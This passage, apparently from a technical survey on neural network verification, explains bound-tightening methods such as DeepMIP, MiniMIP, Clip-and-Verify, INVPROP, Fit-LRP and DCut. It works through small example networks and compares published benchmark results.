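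Zelazny and colleagues demonstrate DeepMIP on a slightly larger network. Its inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃ lie in [−1, 1], and its neurons are

- h₁ = ReLU(i₁ + i₂), h₂ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and h₃ = ReLU(i₃),
- p = h₁ + h₂, q = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ and r = −h₁ + h₂ − h₃,
- the output z = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) + ReLU(r).

Back-substitution gives the bounds [0, 3] for p, [−2, 3] for q and [−3, 2] for r. The upper lines for the ReLUs on q and r are then 0.6q + 1.2 and 0.4r + 1.2.

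| Concretized over | Upper bound on z | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU outputs of the second layer | ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) + ReLU(r) | 8 |
| p, q, r | p + 0.6q + 0.4r + 2.4 | 8 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | 2h₂ + 0.2h₃ + 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Pre-activations of h₂ and h₃ (s₂, s₃) | s₂ + 0.1s₃ + 4.5 | 6.6 |
| i₁, i₂, i₃ | i₁ − i₂ + 0.1i₃ + 4.5 | 6.6 |

The true maximum is 6, which z reaches at i₁ = 1 and i₂ = −1 for any i₃. The solver finds that 2h₂ + 0.2h₃ + 2.4 is always at least 0.4 above z, so DeepMIP subtracts 0.4.

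At this point the expression is a sum of first-layer ReLUs. DeepMIP's second way to use the solver is to maximize this sum directly over the inputs, instead of replacing the ReLUs with lines and correcting for the gap. Zelazny and colleagues give the maximum as 6.4, so their final bound is 6.4 − 0.4 = 6, and they repeat the figure in their conference slides. But the expression reaches 4 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 6.6 at the input (1, −1, 1), so the correct result of these steps is 6.2.

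The remaining 0.2 comes from maximizing the expression and minimizing the gap separately. The expression is largest when i₃ = 1, but the gap shrinks to 0.4 only when i₃ ≤ 0. At (1, −1, 1) the gap is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 instead of 0.4 would have given 6.

DeepMIP can still get a bound of 6 on this network, because the published pseudocode also runs the solver on the expression at each layer and keeps the best bound so far. Maximizing z itself over h₁ and h₂ in [0, 2] and h₃ in [0, 1] gives 6, at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2.

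### MiniMIP and its results

DeepMIP solves more problems for deeper neurons, and many of them return a gap of 0, so Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP, a variant that needs less computation. It runs ordinary back-substitution until the expression is a sum of first-layer ReLUs, then maximizes that sum exactly over the inputs. This takes one solver call per bound at any depth. In the example network, MiniMIP finds the exact maximum of x₇ and x₁₁, but its bound for z stays at 6.6 because all the error comes from the second layer's lines.

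The experiments used four fully connected MNIST networks and the first 1,000 test images. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time. PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes small groups of ReLUs jointly. The α-CROWN column comes from Zelazny and colleagues' own implementation, to which they then added the solver calls.

| Hidden layers | ε | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
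| 5 of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
| 8 of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 of 200 neurons | 0.015 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 of 200 neurons | 0.015 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total proved | | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP verified more than twice as many images as α-CROWN but took about 5.6 times as long. The two share their code, so the extra proofs come from the solver calls. MiniMIP also verified 195 more images than PRIMA and took about 2.5 times as long.

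These 2022 results were obtained on CPUs only and compare MiniMIP with other incomplete methods. β-CROWN with case splits had already verified a larger share of images on networks of the same shapes as those in the first and last rows, though the perturbations may have differed.

The leading tools have since moved further towards combining fast bounds computed on GPUs with case splits. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that β-CROWN verifies 119 properties on a recent CIFAR-100 benchmark and 135 on a benchmark of small ImageNet images, while Marabou verifies none on either.

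Researchers still work on treating neurons jointly, though. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, which Guy Katz of the DeepMIP team co-wrote, computes joint bounds for only a few neurons, chosen with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks and took 17% less time.

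### Cutting a corner off the box

A linear constraint can reduce the domain loss by removing points from a layer's box that no input produces. Suppose the verifier wants to maximize c·v over a box and knows that a·v ≤ b for every reachable v. As with the multipliers for intervals, it can add λ(b − a·v) for any λ ≥ 0. The best bound of this kind is

min over λ ≥ 0 of [λb + max over the box of (c − λa)·v].

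The inner maximum is an ordinary concretization. By linear programming duality, the outer minimum equals the exact maximum of c·v over the points in the box that satisfy the constraint, if there are any.

In the example network, x₃ + x₄ equals 2x₁ and so never exceeds 2. This constraint cuts off the corner (2, 2), which caused the domain loss for x₇. The upper bound there is 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2, and with the multiplier it becomes

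2 + 2λ + 4|0.5 − λ|.

At λ = 0 this is 4, the value from the plain box. At λ = 0.5 it is 3, the same value as substituting back to the inputs gives, and it rises again for larger λ.

The function of λ is always piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some coefficient cⱼ − λaⱼ is zero. The verifier can therefore sort the breakpoints and stop where the slope changes from negative to positive. For x₁₁, whose expression is 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4, the breakpoints are λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75. The function equals 6 at λ = 0, 5.5 at λ = 0.25 and 6.5 at λ = 0.75, so the bound is 5.5.

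Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as packing a knapsack with divisible items. The expression for x₁₁ is largest at the corner (2, 2), where x₃ + x₄ exceeds its limit by 2. Lowering x₄ reduces the expression by 0.25 per unit, and lowering x₃ reduces it by 0.75 per unit. The smallest reduction that meets the limit therefore comes from lowering x₄ from 2 to 0, which reduces the expression by 0.5 and gives 5.5 again. Sorting n variables takes on the order of n log n steps.

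With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. The verifier can adjust the multipliers one at a time, but this can stop short of the best bound. For example, if v₁ and v₂ lie in [−1, 1] with v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0 and v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0, the constraints together imply v₁ ≤ 0, but each alone allows v₁ = 1. If each update moves one multiplier to a value that makes a coefficient zero, the upper bound on v₁ stays at 1. Setting both multipliers to 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.

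### Constraints that cost nothing

A verifier could look for useful constraints by bounding many sums such as x₃ + x₄, but each of these would need its own backward pass. Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, uses constraints on the inputs that the search for a proof produces anyway. They come from two places:

- An output bound that fails to prove the property for a whole input box may still prove it for part of the box. Only the other part needs further work, and a linear inequality describes it.
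- When the search assumes that a neuron's pre-activation is at least 0, the neuron's upper expression must also be at least 0. If it assumes that the pre-activation is at most 0, so must the lower expression be.

To see how the first kind works, suppose the property to prove is x₁₁ < 5.2. The back-substituted expression x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 reaches 5.5, but it does prove the property wherever it is below 5.2. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy

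x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1.2.

Clip-and-Verify has two ways of using such a constraint. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0.7, and since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0.4. The verifier then concretizes its stored expressions over the smaller box, which tightens the intervals of all neurons without a new backward pass. This puts x₃ in [1.1, 2] and x₄ in [−0.3, 0.6]. It follows that x₃, x₇ and x₈ are all positive, so

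x₁₁ = x₇ + x₈ + 1 = 2x₅ + 1 = 2x₃ + 1,

which is at most 5. No input in the remaining part reaches 5.2, and this proves the property without any case split.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and finds the best multiplier separately for each bound. It gives x₃ ≥ 1.4, whereas the smaller box gives only x₃ ≥ 1.1 because it still contains the point (0.7, 0.4), which violates the constraint. Complete clipping takes more time, so on large networks Clip-and-Verify applies it only to the neurons that seem most important.

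Both methods address a gap in earlier practice. β-CROWN can in principle tighten the hidden intervals in every case of a search, but Zhou and colleagues note that implementations usually compute these intervals once at the start and then optimize only the output bound. In their example with three hidden layers, repeating the bound propagation takes 10 seconds per case, while concretizing the stored expressions again takes 0.3 seconds.

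A general linear programming solver would be far slower than complete clipping. In one test, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when stopped after 10 iterations, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, making it about 880 times faster. Their mean errors were similar, at 0.0007 for Gurobi and 0.00085 for complete clipping.

### What clipping saves

The next table covers three VNN-COMP benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input box. They concern the stability of neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys). Each entry gives the number of subproblems and the total time. The last column gives the results with both kinds of clipping used together.

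| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cuts the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, so the average time per subproblem rises almost 20-fold. On nn4sys, complete clipping halves the number of subproblems but makes the verifier 80% slower. Relaxed clipping saves time on all three benchmarks. The number of properties proved rises by one on acasxu and doesn't change on the other two.

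Clipping helps more on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues report in their slides that verification time for a cart-pole controller fell from 1,602 seconds to 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. For a simulated quadrotor, the verifier did not finish within three days without clipping, but took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 with complete clipping. When the region was larger, it finished only with complete clipping, in about 29 hours.

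On image classifiers, where the search splits neurons instead of inputs, the gains are moderate. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on the ImageNet benchmark. Adding it to BICCOS, a verifier that learns extra constraints from cases it has already ruled out, raised the numbers from 121 to 131 and from 138 to 144.

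### Exact concretization over a polytope

The input region of a control problem is often a polytope with slanted sides, or a union of several polytopes, so the constraints are given from the start. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) concretizes the final expression exactly over such a region by solving one small linear program per polytope and keeping the largest result. This avoids the problem with adjusting multipliers one at a time and can handle nonconvex regions.

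The example is a spacecraft approaching a dock. The allowed positions form an octagon with a square cut out around the dock, and this region is divided into four convex pieces. For one of the speed limits, concretizing over the enclosing box gives an upper bound of 23.1, but proving the property requires a negative bound. Concretizing the same expression over the exact region gives −0.82, which proves the property at once.

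Fit-LRP still builds the ReLU lines over the enclosing box, so it removes the last domain loss but doesn't tighten the expression. The linear programs are small because there are few inputs (four in the spacecraft problem), and the verifier solves them only for the final bound. In the preprint's experiments, exact concretization reduced the number of branches on the hardest region by a factor of 47. An image classifier whose input region is already a box would gain nothing from exact concretization.

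### Using the output to tighten hidden layers

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which came before Clip-and-Verify and also restricts attention to possible counterexamples. INVPROP builds the output constraint into the backward pass.

For the property x₁₁ < 5.2, a counterexample has x₁₁ − 5.2 ≥ 0. Subtracting a nonnegative multiple of this can only lower x₃, so for every counterexample

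x₃ ≥ x₃ − γ(x₁₁ − 5.2), for any γ ≥ 0.

A backward pass from the output replaces x₁₁ with x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4. At γ = 2, the right-hand side becomes 2.4 − x₁, which is at least 1.4. At γ = 0, the bound is −2, the same as in ordinary back-substitution.

On this small network, the result is the same as with complete clipping. In general, INVPROP can find tighter bounds because it optimizes γ together with the lower slopes, while Clip-and-Verify reuses stored expressions. INVPROP also combines the coefficients of the hidden neuron and the output before choosing lines for the layers that precede that neuron.

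The drawback is a circular dependence. Ordinary intervals depend only on earlier layers, but the bound on x₃ now also depends on the lines for x₅, x₆ and x₁₀. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly, using the tightest intervals found so far. In the example, the first round shows that x₃ is positive for every counterexample, and the second can use this to show that there is no counterexample.

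The resulting intervals hold only for counterexamples. For ordinary inputs, x₃ can be as low as −2, so a verifier can't reuse the bound of 1.4 to prove a different property.

Kotha and colleagues developed INVPROP mainly for the reverse problem of enclosing all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. The initial intervals provide almost no information in that problem, because the inputs only have to be valid. In one test, they enclosed the states from which a simple controller would hit an obstacle ten steps later. Their enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with about 4,021 times for the previous method. Repeating the rounds accounted for about four orders of magnitude of the improvement.

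The gains are smaller for robustness proofs. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the total from 149 proofs to 154. On an object detection network with 167,000 neurons, 116 of the 464 properties could not be proved immediately. α,β-CROWN proved 48 of these within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP on the last two hidden layers raised this to 54. Kotha and colleagues restrict INVPROP to layers near the output here because the computation needed to refine all layers grows with the square of the depth.

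### Splitting along a slanted boundary

A verifier that splits the input box usually halves it along one input. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show a property that such splits can never prove. Their network has inputs x and y in [0, 1] and computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

which equals the larger of the two inputs and so never exceeds 1. The first ReLU is stable. The second is unstable, and its upper line gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output.

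However many times the verifier halves the box, one piece contains the corner (1, 1). In that piece y − x takes both signs, so the second neuron remains unstable. If x lies in [1 − 2⁻ⁿ, 1] after n halvings and y is still in [0, 1], the upper bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

A single cut along y = x solves the problem. On one side the second neuron is active and the output is exactly y, and on the other it is inactive and the output is exactly x. Since x and y are both at most 1, so is the output.

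Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes this cut by rotating the coordinates. Its new inputs are proportional to y − x and x + y, so the cut becomes an interval bound on the first. A linear programming solver finds the intervals of the new inputs, and a linear layer in front of the network converts the new inputs back to x and y.

The rotation introduces its own domain loss, because the rotated box around each half of the square contains points outside the square. On the half where y ≥ x, the output bound is still 1.5 in the new coordinates. DCut therefore records that the second neuron is active there and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, where the output expression is y and the bound is 1.

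For neurons in deeper layers, the lower and upper expressions usually differ, so one cut is not enough. DCut then creates up to three subproblems:

1. The lower expression is at least 0, so the neuron is active.
2. The upper expression is at most 0, so the neuron is inactive.
3. The lower expression is at most 0 and the upper one at least 0, so the neuron may remain unstable.

Because of the third case, the search is not guaranteed to finish.

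Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which have five inputs. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the instances. In one instance, it proved the property with 64 verified subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. Some of this difference may come from the relaxation, because DCut uses Neurify's parallel lines while ReluVal often replaces an unstable neuron's expressions with constants. DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to time spent in the linear programming solver.
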